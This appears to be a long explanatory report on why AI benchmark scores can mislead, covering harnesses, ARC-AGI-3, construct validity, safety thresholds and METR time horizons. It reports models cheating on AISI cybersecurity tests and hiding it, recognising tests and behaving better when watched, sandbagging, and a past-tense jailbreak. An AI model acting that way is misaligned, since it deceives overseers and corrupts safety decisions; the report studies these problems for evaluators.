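| Harness | SWE-bench Verified, Kimi K2 Thinking | up to 15% |
| Programming interface | SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI models | up to 3%, according to OpenAI |
| Programming interface | tau-bench (customer service), a MiniMax model | 23 points, according to MiniMax |

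The prompt no longer matters much on simple question-and-answer tests. On tests for agents, the harness matters more than any other part of the setup because it determines which tools the model has. The ARC-AGI-3 results below are strong evidence that the problem will not fade as models improve, although Epoch AI found larger effects on weaker models.

A model's score can also depend on which company runs it. Anyone can host an open-weight model, so testers often rent access from an outside provider. Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA Diamond through different providers, kept everything else constant, and found that every model's score varied by provider. Some providers cut answers off early or returned nothing. Others rejected requests because too many had arrived at once. One ignored the setting for how much reasoning the model should do, so the low, medium and high settings all performed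 alike. The problems were worst for newer models, which are the ones people most want to test quickly.

In this experiment, Epoch AI retried failed requests up to three times and counted any that still failed as wrong answers. If a model would get 80% right but 5% of its requests still fail, it scores 76%. For its published results, Epoch AI normally keeps retrying until the errors are gone, so the experiment exaggerates the effect on a careful tester's scores, but it is a fair guide to what a hurried tester might publish.

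Some errors remove tasks from a test. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks when it tested o3 and o4-mini, because it couldn't get the rest to work on its systems. The missing 23 tasks are 4.6% of the test, which is larger than many of the gaps between leading models' scores.

Epoch AI advises choosing the setup to suit the purpose. A simple standard harness is usually enough for comparing models. To find out what the best models can do, testers need the leading products, such as Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, even though this makes results harder to reproduce. Tuning a harness separately for each model also risks optimizing for the benchmark.

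### ARC-AGI-3: 70.3% or 100%

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games, gives the clearest example of one model with two very different scores. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a harness adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

The standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and between moves a model keeps only the notes it wrote. The adapted harness adds the OpenAI memory features that had roughly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. In ARC Prize's detailed comparison for the earlier GPT-6 Astra, the extra memory affected the score far more than the amount of reasoning did. With the standard harness, the score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on the reasoning setting. With the adapted harness, it was between 96.7% and 99.9% at every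 setting, even with reasoning turned off.

More computing power doesn't explain the gap, since at the highest setting the adapted run cost about $17,300 and the standard one about $26,100. A model that loses its earlier reasoning may have to work out the same things again, which raises the cost of the run and lowers the score.

The standard score is better for comparing models under identical conditions or tracking progress over time. But identical conditions can still favor some models over others. A harness that throws away hidden reasoning is a bigger handicap for a model that relies on it than for one that writes good notes. The adapted score is closer to what a customer would get, because OpenAI sells these memory features to everyone who builds on its models. It is also more relevant for ruling out an ability, since a low score may only mean that the setup was poor.

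ARC Prize now reports both. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet accepts general features that any customer can use, provided that testers state the settings and the cost. He does not accept a harness that was built to solve this benchmark or that contains knowledge of its format. Chollet acknowledged that using different settings for different companies might make comparisons less equal.

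Test settings can even reverse a ranking. In the summer of 2026, Claude Opus 5 led GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3 by 30.2% to 7.8%. OpenAI then turned on Sol's memory features and announced a score of 38.3%, ahead of Opus 5. That score isn't directly comparable with the 7.8% because it came from the public games, where Sol did better even with the official harness.

Neither harness shows how well a model would perform outside the games. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI used GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% score to declare the era of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn anything a person can. ARC Prize disagreed. It considers the result real progress, but the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and it had said from the start that a full score would not be proof of AGI.

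### Cheating

A model can also get a high score by breaking the rules. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, looked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests. In July 2026 it published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which reports that every model AISI checked tried to cheat at least some of the time. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the five models came from OpenAI and Anthropic, and GPT-5.4's rate of attempted cheating was 14.1%.

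In these tests, a model has to find a hidden string of characters inside a simulated computer system. The tasks involve hacking, but each has rules about which systems and methods are allowed. AISI counted it as cheating when a model broke the rules or went outside the task's limits to reach the goal, whether or not the model meant to deceive anyone. Models searched the internet for solutions, targeted systems that were not part of the exercise, or looked for ways to get the answer out of the testing software. In one case, AISI had set up a task incorrectly, so it was impossible to solve. The model kept trying to get around the problem until it set off a security alert, though it did no damage.

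AISI used an AI monitor to read the records of each attempt. It tuned the monitor to avoid false alarms and expects that some cases were missed, so the true rates of cheating are probably higher. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less than others. AISI suspects that the details of training matter more than ability.

These figures count attempts to cheat, many of which failed. AISI also reads the records by hand before it publishes a capability score, and as far as it knows, no cheating has inflated its published results. The finding is therefore mostly a reason to doubt scores from testers who don't check for cheating. Checking is slow and may not always produce a usable score. For example, cheating seriously affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, which rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete.

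AISI found that neither asking a model whether it cheated nor reading its written reasoning was a reliable way to detect cheating. When asked, models did not consistently admit it, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating, and in some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

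Even when testers catch every case of cheating, they have to decide how to score it. Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 tasks honestly and another 14 by cheating. Its score is 64% if the cheated tasks count as solved, 50% if they count as failures, and 58% if testers exclude them. Counting them as failures may be too harsh, because the model might have solved some of them honestly without the shortcut. A range of 50% to 64% would be more informative than any single score, but leaderboards usually have space for only one.

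### Models that recognize a test

Models can also sometimes detect that they are being tested, and this may change what they do. In one small example, GPT-5.2 recalled the `edit_only` parameter while reasoning about the Django task, then predicted that hidden tests would check the new behavior. It wrote its code for those tests, although an ordinary user asking for the same fix would have had no hidden tests. This can raise a model's score on a programming benchmark without making the model more useful.

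Newer models may have a similar problem. Mowshowitz thinks that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is a reviewer's impression, not a measurement, but it fits the mostly negative user feedback that Mowshowitz collected on a model with excellent benchmark scores. Mowshowitz also worries about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it could. A model might do this if it had learned that high scores on some tests lead to restrictions, and its low score would then look like room to improve.

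Recognition matters most in tests of behavior, where a model that recognizes a test can behave well during it. Suppose a model would break a rule in 10% of real cases, but recognizes 80% of test cases and never breaks the rule in those. Testers will see violations in only 2% of test cases. If the next version recognizes 95% of test cases, the measured rate will fall to 0.5%, and the model will look four times safer although its behavior in real use hasn't changed.

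To measure the effect, testers would have to run the same tasks with and without signs of a test and compare the results. Such comparisons have been scarce in tests of whether models secretly work against their users or developers. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* covers an earlier AISI report that criticized many of these tests for relying on anecdotes and lacking hypotheses or control conditions. Without a control, it's hard to tell whether a model behaved well because it is safe or because the scenario looked artificial. Bad behavior is just as hard to interpret, since the model may have treated the scenario as fiction.

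### Does the test measure what its name suggests?

A benchmark can measure the wrong thing even when its answers are correct, its harness is suitable and the models are honest. For *Measuring what Matters*, Andrew Bean and 28 other experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading AI conferences and found that nearly all had a weakness in at least one area of construct validity.

Some of the weaknesses are basic. About 22% of the benchmarks did not define what they were measuring. Among those that did, 47.8% used a contested definition, as tests of "harmlessness" often do. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Only 16.0% used error estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and only 53.4% gave any evidence that the test was valid.

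The choice of questions can also bias a test without anyone noticing. In 12.3% of the benchmarks, all the questions came from whatever material was easiest to get, and another 27.0% relied partly on such material. The review gives the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without a calculator, so its problems use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. Language models have trouble with large numbers, so a good score on AIME doesn't show that a model can solve similar problems with less convenient numbers.

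The review covers only conference papers up to 2024, so it leaves out most of the agent tests that matter in late 2026, as well as benchmarks that labs released without peer review. Two reviewers reading the same paper agreed only moderately. Reviewers also judged benchmarks mainly by what their papers reported, but a test with a poor write-up may still work, and a careful definition doesn't guarantee that the questions match it.

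Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, looked at the scores themselves. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and ranked the models on each one. If two benchmarks both measure reasoning, they should rank the models in much the same order, while the rankings from a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark should differ more.

Rankings on capability tests of different abilities often agreed as well as rankings on tests of the same ability, so labels such as "reasoning" and "knowledge" may not describe separate abilities. Safety tests meant to measure the same thing often disagreed. In some cases, two tests with the same style of question agreed better than two tests of the same concept.

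BBQ, a test of social bias, is the most worrying example. Desai and colleagues found that model rankings based on its accuracy score were closer to those from reasoning tests than to those from other bias tests. A model could therefore improve its score by reasoning better, without becoming any less biased. This score is often the only measure of bias that labs report when they release a model.

A more favorable explanation for the capability results is that the tests may agree because some models really are better at almost everything. Epoch AI also finds that benchmarks largely agree on how to rank models, and for that reason combines them into a single measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Both views may be right. The models in the study by Desai and colleagues ranged from very small to very large, and large models tend to do better on every test, which would produce strong agreement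 whatever the tests measured. Two leading models of similar size could still have quite different strengths. The study also left out tasks with several steps, so it doesn't show whether tests of agents have the same problem.

### How much better is the higher score?

Suppose all of these problems have been solved, and one model scores 60% on a mathematics test while another scores 40%. The first is probably better at mathematics. Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that we can't say how much better, because benchmark scores can rank models but don't measure the distance between them.

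Lewis separates two steps that people often treat as one. The first goes from the score to whatever the test measures, and the second goes from there to what we care about. Both steps can be imprecise and still preserve the ranking, since the better mathematician will usually score higher even on a mediocre test. But a claim about the size of a gap needs both steps to be almost exact. They are in sprinting, where someone who takes twice as long to run 100 meters is about half as fast. Running speed also helps a football player, but we wouldn't say that a player who runs 10% faster is 10% better.

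The size of the gap between scores of 60% and 40% depends on an arbitrary choice of measure. The stronger model is 20 points ahead, with 50% more correct answers and a third fewer mistakes. Its odds of answering correctly are 2.25 times as good (60 to 40, compared with 40 to 60). All four figures are accurate, but none measures how much better the model is at mathematics.

The choice of description also affects which gains look large. Going from 50% to 51% and going from 98% to 99% are both gains of one percentage point, but the first raises the odds of success by about 4%, while the second roughly doubles them. Which gain matters more depends on the use. Lewis gives the example of an autopilot, which is useless until it is almost perfect, so the last fraction of a percent matters most. For scientific breakthroughs, however, even a low success rate could be transformative.

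More sophisticated methods don't fully escape the problem. The Epoch Capabilities Index assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. If α is 1, a model one unit below the difficulty scores 27%, an equal match scores 50%, and models two and three units above it score 88% and 95%. The step from 50% to 88% therefore counts as two units of capability, and the much smaller step from 88% to 95% counts as one.

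Those distances depend on the assumed shape of the curve. Lewis notes that a straight line cut off at the top and bottom fits the data about equally well, but considers this a fairly minor issue because overall progress would look much the same with either curve. The more serious problem is that people design new benchmarks to separate the latest models, so the benchmarks change along with the models they measure.

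Lewis applies this to an apparent speed-up in AI progress in 2024. That year, labs began to release reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and benchmark makers began to release many more tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. Lewis roughly estimates that benchmarks from 2024 onward separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. Steady progress could then have looked like an acceleration because the new tests suited the new models. Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive, and a real acceleration would fit the same data.

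The argument is convincing about general capability, which has no natural unit. It is weaker when people care about the tasks themselves. If a company has 1,000 invoices to process, a model that handles 900 correctly saves it work on 300 more invoices than a model that handles 600. Lewis accepts something close to this and recommends replacing broad questions about capability with specific ones. For example, to judge whether AI is a serious cybersecurity risk, one could look at actual incidents, the price of insurance and the number of newly reported software flaws, along with test scores.

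Knowing which model scored higher is enough for many decisions, such as which of two models to buy, as long as the testers ran both under comparable conditions. But a claim that progress is speeding up, or that one release was a bigger advance than another, needs a scale on which equal gains in score mean equal gains in ability. Benchmark percentages do not provide one, even if every task is sound, so a rise from 40% to 60% may not be the same improvement as a rise from 60% to 80%.

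## What must a benchmark show to inform a safety decision?

A lab deciding whether to release a model needs to know whether it can do something specific and dangerous, such as guiding an untrained person through making a known pathogen, rather than how much better it is than the last model. A benchmark helps with that only if a dangerous model and a harmless one would probably get different results on it, and many good benchmarks don't meet this condition.

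### From threshold to decision

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted twelve companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. The frameworks rely heavily on if-then commitments, in which a lab describes a dangerous level of ability (a capability threshold), tests new models for it, and promises stronger safeguards if a model reaches it.

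OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives novices (anyone with a basic technical background in a relevant field) enough help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, to create a known threat. OpenAI must then have safeguards against misuse in place before release. A model reaches the "Critical" threshold if, for example, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI would then halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

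Nobody can test for the High threshold directly, because that would mean asking novices to make weapons. Testers use substitutes, such as questions about laboratory work, and need an argument that connects the score to the threshold. OpenAI therefore sets thresholds only for dangers it can measure with tests that closely track the potential for harm. It keeps some other worrying abilities on a research list, partly because nobody can yet measure them rigorously.

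Labs also need a warning before a model reaches the threshold, so the score that triggers action should be lower than the score expected of a dangerous model. In a 2024 discussion under the post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, an Anthropic employee said the company calls this lower score a "yellow line". A model that passes it isn't necessarily dangerous, but Anthropic can no longer rule out that it has reached the "red line", the actual threshold.

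The threshold itself can be unclear. Anthropic (2026) had to clarify its threshold for AI research in April, after readers pointed out problems with the wording. Better test questions don't help when the threshold is vague, because testers don't know what to test for.

### Ruling danger out and ruling it in

A low score can be evidence that a model's ability is below some level. This helps rule out a danger when the dangerous act requires the ability that the test measures. For example, suppose that making a certain pathogen always requires working out why laboratory steps failed. A model that can't do this even in writing can't guide a novice through the whole process. A high score doesn't show that a model is dangerous, because the model may still fail at other steps.

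To show that an AI model poses a danger, a test needs tasks close to the whole dangerous act, so that success is strong evidence that the model can cause harm. The 2025 *Request for Proposals* from Open Philanthropy, a large philanthropic funder, asked for such tests because existing ones were mostly useful for ruling dangers out.

Harder tests are not always better, because a model can fail a test that is harder than the dangerous act and still be dangerous. A model that scores poorly on designing new pathogens, for instance, might still be able to help a novice make a known one. A test used to rule out a danger should therefore be no harder than the act itself. Showing that the danger exists requires a test at least as hard as the act.

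Labs can end up unable to show that a model's risk is either low or high. Anthropic (2026) described this "zone of ambiguity" in February, when it released the third version of its safety framework. Its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the same tests were too weak to show that the risk was high.

### Illustration: one test, before and after saturation

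Suppose, using invented numbers, that 200 of 1,000 models (20%) are dangerous. A test consists of tasks that a dangerous model should be able to do, so passing is the bad result. Of the dangerous models, 196 (98%) pass and 4 fail.

The value of the test depends on how many of the 800 harmless models also pass:

| Harmless models that pass | Total that fail | Chance that a failing model is dangerous | Total that pass | Chance that a passing model is dangerous |
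|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 724 | 0.6% | 276 | 71% |
| 95% | 44 | 9% | 956 | 20.5% |

Suppose 200 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and 196 of those pass the test. If 10% of harmless models also pass, the test is very informative. Only 4 of the 724 models that fail are dangerous, so failing cuts a model's chance of being dangerous from 20% to about 0.6%. If 95% of harmless models pass, a model that passes has a 20.5% chance of being dangerous, almost the same as before the test. Failing would still lower that chance, but only 44 of the 1,000 models fail.

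The same result follows from Bayes' rule:

odds of danger after passing = odds before × (share of dangerous models that pass ÷ share of harmless models that pass)

The odds before the test are 1 to 4, or 0.25. In the first case, the ratio is 98/10 = 9.8, which raises the odds to 2.45, a probability of 71%. In the second, the ratio is 98/95 = 1.03, so the odds barely change.

The harmless models in the second case could have learned more biology without becoming dangerous. In this way, saturation can make a test lose its value for safety decisions even when it has no flawed questions and nobody cheats.

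### When a low score is reassuring

In this example, a low score is reassuring because 98% of dangerous models are assumed to pass. A pass rate that high requires good *elicitation*, meaning enough effort to get each model's best performance. If the testers use a poor harness or too few attempts, and only 70% of dangerous models pass, then 60 dangerous models fail along with 720 harmless ones. The testers would see the same low scores as before, but a failing model would now have a 7.7% chance of being dangerous, about fourteen times the earlier figure.

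Elicitation can make a large difference to a model's score. Open Philanthropy's call cites a study in which further training raised GPT-4's performance by 26 percentage points, while changes to the software around the model had no statistically significant effect. But OpenAI's memory features roughly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3, so testers can't assume that one method will be enough for every model. Bengio and colleagues conclude that this sensitivity to elicitation makes it hard to prove with high confidence that a model can't do a dangerous task.

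The score must also reflect the model's full ability. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests may score low even though it can produce the answers, and someone who gets around the refusals could still obtain them. A model may also sandbag, which means deliberately performing below its ability. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers have observed this in experiments.

One way to study sandbagging is to train a model to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. Open Philanthropy points to work showing that a little further training can restore the hidden ability. But a model that hides an ability on its own might resist this retraining more than one that researchers trained to hide it. If OpenAI finds that a model sandbags, its framework calls for either an elicitation method that overcomes the problem or a conservative estimate of what the model could have scored.

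Leaked answers and cheating usually raise scores, so they are less serious than errors that lower scores when the aim is to rule a danger out. If a model still scores low after seeing some of the answers, the case for an upper bound on its ability is stronger. Leaks and cheating are a serious problem when the aim is to show that a danger exists, because a high score may then reflect memory or a loophole.

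### Rankings and levels

Much of the scientific case for benchmarks concerns how they rank models. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, argues in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that rankings often stay the same on new data even when the scores change.

His best evidence comes from image recognition. Popular models rank in largely the same order on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, as they do on ImageNet. Researchers also built a dataset called ImageNot from messy web data, making it as different from ImageNet as possible in everything but size. When they trained the main model designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. But the accuracy figures don't carry over, even between similar datasets.

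Hardt thinks the case is weaker for language models. Because they train on much of the internet, a worse model may score higher simply because it has seen more material like the test. In benchmarks that combine many tasks, adding weak models to the comparison can change the order of the best ones. AI judges could grade work that people can't, but they favor their own answers. When a new model is at least as good as the judge, even the best statistical correction helps no more than doubling the number of answers with reliable human grades.

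In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) propose correcting for unequal preparation by giving every model the same training for a benchmark before testing it. They found that existing benchmarks often rank language models in contradictory ways, even when meant to test similar skills, and that the rankings agreed much better after this training.

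Even a perfect ranking of models doesn't show whether any of them is dangerous enough to need safeguards. Suppose three models score 30%, 40% and 50% on one set of questions about laboratory work, and 60%, 70% and 80%, in the same order, on another set that looks equally relevant. If the AI company adds safeguards at 55%, the first set triggers them for none of the models and the second for all three. The company needs to know on which set a score of 55% corresponds to that much danger, and it can't learn this from the ranking.

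Rankings can still help with models that are behind the leaders. If a new model is weaker at every relevant task than one already shown to be below the threshold, it is probably below the threshold too. This doesn't work for the most capable new model, which is usually the one people worry about most.

The training that Zhang and colleagues recommend also changes what a score measures, from what the released model can do to its potential after preparation. For an open-weight model, potential may be the more relevant measure, because anyone can train it further.

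A test can be useful for a safety decision even if it is useless for ranking models. Suppose the five best models all score 2% on a set of hacking tasks, with good elicitation, and any serious attack would require completing those tasks. The test couldn't show which model is best, and Akhtar and colleagues' index would give it the maximum value for saturation. But the scores would be strong evidence that none of the five could carry out such an attack. The Arena leaderboard, by contrast, ranks models, but its ratings have no known connection to any danger.

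### Safety tests that follow general ability

Labs also use benchmarks to show that a model behaves well, for instance that it is truthful or unbiased. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examines how many of these tests measure something separate from general ability. The title refers to presenting ordinary improvements in ability as progress on safety.

The study gave each of 26 chat models a general ability score based on 12 ordinary benchmarks, such as MMLU. The score came from principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of benchmark scores that differs most across models. That combination captured about 71% of the variation. The study then compared the models' ranking by general ability with their ranking on each safety test, scored so that higher always meant safer. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are the same, and −1 means one is the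 reverse of the other.

| What the test is meant to show | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics (ETHICS) | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.81 |
| Lack of bias when the question has a clear answer (BBQ) | 0.77 |
| Resistance to human-written prompts that try to bypass safeguards | −0.31 |
| Lack of bias when the question is ambiguous (BBQ) | −0.37 |
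| Not just telling users what they want to hear | −0.67 |
| Lack of knowledge useful for biological weapons (WMDP) | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues found that scores on about half of the safety tests they studied closely followed models' general ability. On those tests, a lab can get a better safety score just by training a larger model. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes questions with clear answers as a comparison for its ambiguous ones, but Ren and colleagues note that Google DeepMind reported the score on the clear questions as a safety result.

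More capable models know more about biology, including the dangerous parts, and a test of dangerous ability should detect that, so the strongly negative figure for weapons knowledge is not a flaw in the test. The findings undermine claims that a model is safer because its score rose, but not the use of tests to check whether a model has reached a dangerous level of ability.

The exact correlations might differ among the leading models of late 2026, because the models studied were from 2024 or earlier and, like those that Desai and colleagues tested, varied widely in size. Ren and colleagues recommend that makers of new safety tests report their tests' correlation with general ability, which is still good advice because the calculation takes little work.

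Desai and colleagues later found that BBQ's accuracy score tracks reasoning, which supports the main concern. But a low correlation with general ability doesn't prove that a test is good, as Ren and colleagues themselves warned. When safety tests with the same stated purpose give conflicting results, at least some must be measuring something other than what they are meant to measure, even if it isn't general ability.

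A safety test's scores might correlate weakly with general ability only because some labs trained for the test and others did not. After Zhang and colleagues gave every model the same preparation, a single factor explained 85% of the variation in scores. They suspect that many of the smaller differences between benchmarks in ordinary testing come from how much each model has trained on similar tasks, which could also be true of safety tests.

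### The evaluation gap

A test can measure an ability well and still be a poor guide to what happens after release. Bengio and colleagues call this the *evaluation gap*. Their report draws on more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries, and concludes that test results before release don't reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice.

Many tests don't measure the ability they are supposed to, as the previous section described. Sandbagging adds to this problem.

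Even accurate scores may not predict behavior in real use. In one study, language models trained to sound warmer had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher than more reliable versions with similar benchmark scores. Their errors included supporting conspiracy theories and giving unsafe medical advice. Another study found that a model's accuracy when tested alone did not reliably predict how well people performed with its help. This matters for thresholds like OpenAI's, which concern what a novice can do with a model.

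Testers also can't think of everything that users will try. For example, researchers got past some models' safeguards by rewriting harmful requests in the past tense.

Benchmark scores can make a model look better or worse than it is. They more often overstate practical usefulness. In one case, an agent wrote working code, but people had to do a lot of work on its documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it. But testers can also miss a dangerous ability if the model deliberately underperforms or if they don't find an effective way to use it. Labs therefore can't correct the scores by subtracting a fixed amount from each one.

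The report's evidence ends in December 2025, and models have become much more capable since then. Their test results can still differ from their behavior in deployment, since a more capable model may also be better at recognizing tests.

*A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a 2026 commentary on the OECD's AI policy site, recommends testing throughout a system's life, including after release, and suggests different tests for labs and for the companies that build on their models. Testing after release should help with problems such as bad medical advice, which operators can detect and correct. It helps less with weapons, where the first clear evidence of misuse might be an attack. Labs also can't recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

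### Criteria for a useful safety benchmark

These problems suggest six criteria. The table compares them with Open Philanthropy's 2025 call and with *Two new RFPs on the real-world impacts of LLMs*, a slide presentation about the calls it opened in November 2023.

| Criterion | What happens without it | Closest requirement in Open Philanthropy's calls |
|---|---|---|
| Headroom around the threshold | Harmless and dangerous models get similar scores | Tasks that are hard for world-class experts and take them days or more |
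| A known link to real harm | Nobody can tell what a score means for risk | Relevance to a plausible catastrophe, and construct validity |
| Sound tasks and grading | Errors push models across the line in either direction | Good scientific practice (2025), objective and consistent grading (2023) |
| Resistance to cheating and leaks | A high score may not reflect ability | A private set of tasks, with scores compared between private and public sets |
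| Results in time for the decision | The lab releases the model first | Easy and cheap to run (2023 only) |
| A stated consequence for each result | People can decide what a score means after seeing it | None |

The largest difference concerns the last two criteria. Open Philanthropy was choosing which tests to fund, so it understandably concentrated on the tests themselves. But a lab can have an excellent test and still get the results too late. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial of biological risk and found that more powerful models become available before such studies finish.

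Labs need to state the consequences of a score in advance because they have a commercial interest in the result. If a lab decides only afterward whether 60% is a dangerous score, it can find reasons to call it acceptable. The statement should also cover unclear results, which are common. Open Philanthropy treated part of this problem as an open research question, asking how anyone could be confident that a high score justified action.

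The emphasis on difficulty makes the most sense for confirming that a danger exists. Under the 2023 call, the hardest tasks were supposed to take experts at least several hours, and by early 2025 the requirement had risen to days. The later call gave FrontierMath as an example of a challenging benchmark, and GPT-6 Astra has since solved almost all of its hardest tier. Harder tasks delay saturation, but ruling a danger out also requires tasks that are no harder than the dangerous act.

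Open Philanthropy also limited the 2025 call to tests of agents, because it believed most catastrophic risks would come from AI systems that can pursue complex goals with little supervision. This limit is reasonable for automated hacking or AI research, but too narrow as a general rule, because a model can help a novice make a weapon just by answering questions.

The 2025 call listed comparisons with people as a bonus, "where relevant". These comparisons should be essential for any threshold that refers to novices or experts. Without them, nobody knows whether a score of 40% is worse than a novice would get alone or better than most specialists would get.

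Partial credit was another bonus because, according to the 2023 presentation, funders wanted to avoid sudden jumps in scores, which leave little time to prepare. Suppose a task has ten steps, each with the same independent chance of success, and a model gets credit only if it completes all ten. A model that is 80% reliable on each step completes the task 11% of the time, and one that is 95% reliable completes it 60% of the time. A lab that looked only at completed tasks might be surprised by the second result, but scores for individual steps would have shown how close the first model was.

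### Will any current benchmark rule out danger in 2027?

In April 2026, a METR researcher wrote in a personal capacity that if AI progress continued at its current rate, it was likely that by mid-2027 no score on a benchmark from 2026 or earlier could rule out dangerous abilities in the leading models.

The forecast is partly about saturation. Models were passing difficult tests within about a year, and harder replacements take time to build. Events since April fit this view. In August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. But cybersecurity is only one area of danger, and OpenAI relied on expert assessments as well as test results. Tests for other dangers could take longer to saturate, especially if the dangerous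 act requires something that models still do badly.

The researcher's more basic point was that if models keep improving, some will eventually be dangerous, and an accurate test will then stop being reassuring, even if new questions are added.

In the earlier illustration, 98% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones pass the good version of the test. Suppose that 80% of the 1,000 models are now dangerous, instead of 20%. Only 196 models fail, and a failing model has an 8% chance of being dangerous, up from 0.6%. The test is as accurate as before, and about 98% of passing models are dangerous. A pass is therefore a good reason to add safeguards, but the test can seldom justify going without them.

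## How did the best-known measure of long tasks reach its limit?

METR, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, California, rates AI models by their *time horizon*. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. This gives the rating a natural unit, which benchmark percentages lack. METR's chart of these ratings has become one of the most influential in AI. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that labs compete over their scores and that investors study the chart for signs of a speed-up or a slowdown.

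The scale has no upper end, but METR can place a model on it only by finding tasks that the model often fails. In 2026, METR ran short of such tasks.

### From human working times to a time horizon

METR first finds out how long each task takes people. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. If two people finish in 2 and 8 hours, the length is √(2 × 8) = 4 hours. For tasks without reliable human times, METR uses expert estimates or the times from its own quality checks.

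METR then chooses a harness for the model and adjusts it on a small set of practice tasks. The model makes six separate attempts at every task in a larger set, and a program grades the results. METR checks for cheating using AI models, keyword searches and human reviewers, and rescores attempts where necessary. The whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

METR then fits a logistic curve, the same S-shaped curve σ that the Epoch Capabilities Index uses, to predict the chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length:

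P(success) = σ(β(log₂ H − log₂ t))

Here t is the length of the task, H is the model's time horizon, and β is how steeply success falls each time the length doubles. When a task is as long as the horizon, the two logarithms cancel and the predicted chance of success is 50%. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, the shorter length at which the same curve crosses 80%.

The measure works only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for models. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that human time strongly predicted whether a model would succeed. METR attributed this to agents struggling to string many steps together, even though they often had the skill for each one. On the original set of tasks, the best models' horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

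### What a 12-hour horizon does not mean

The hours in a 12-hour horizon measure the difficulty of the task, not how long a model can work unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

A model's time horizon also doesn't mean that it has an even chance on every task of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR found that, on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

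The human times come from people new to the task. METR compares them to a new hire or a freelancer, who would need longer than someone who already knows the project. Many short tasks also don't add up to a long one. Solving 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems counts as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could share the work.

Finally, the time horizon applies mainly to software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. A model with an 8-hour horizon is therefore a long way from being able to do every office worker's daily job.

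### What happens when long tasks run out

The numbers below are an illustration, not METR's data. Suppose β is 0.6 and the longest tasks in a test are twelve that take 8 hours each. The table shows how many of these twelve tasks models with different horizons should solve on average, and how many they would solve of twelve 64-hour tasks if the testers had them.

| Time horizon | Expected successes on twelve 8-hour tasks | Expected successes on twelve 64-hour tasks |
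|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 4.3 | 1.0 |
| 16 hours | 7.7 | 2.8 |
| 64 hours | 10.3 | 6.0 |
| 256 hours | 11.4 | 9.2 |

Each row has four times the horizon of the row above. On the 8-hour tasks, the first fourfold increase adds more than three successes, but the last adds only about one. By contrast, the 64-hour tasks distinguish well among strong models but poorly among weak ones.

Chance can easily hide the difference between a 16-hour and a 64-hour horizon. If each result is independent, a model with a 16-hour horizon has about a one in seven chance of solving ten or more of the 8-hour tasks, and a model with a 64-hour horizon has about a one in thirteen chance of solving eight or fewer.

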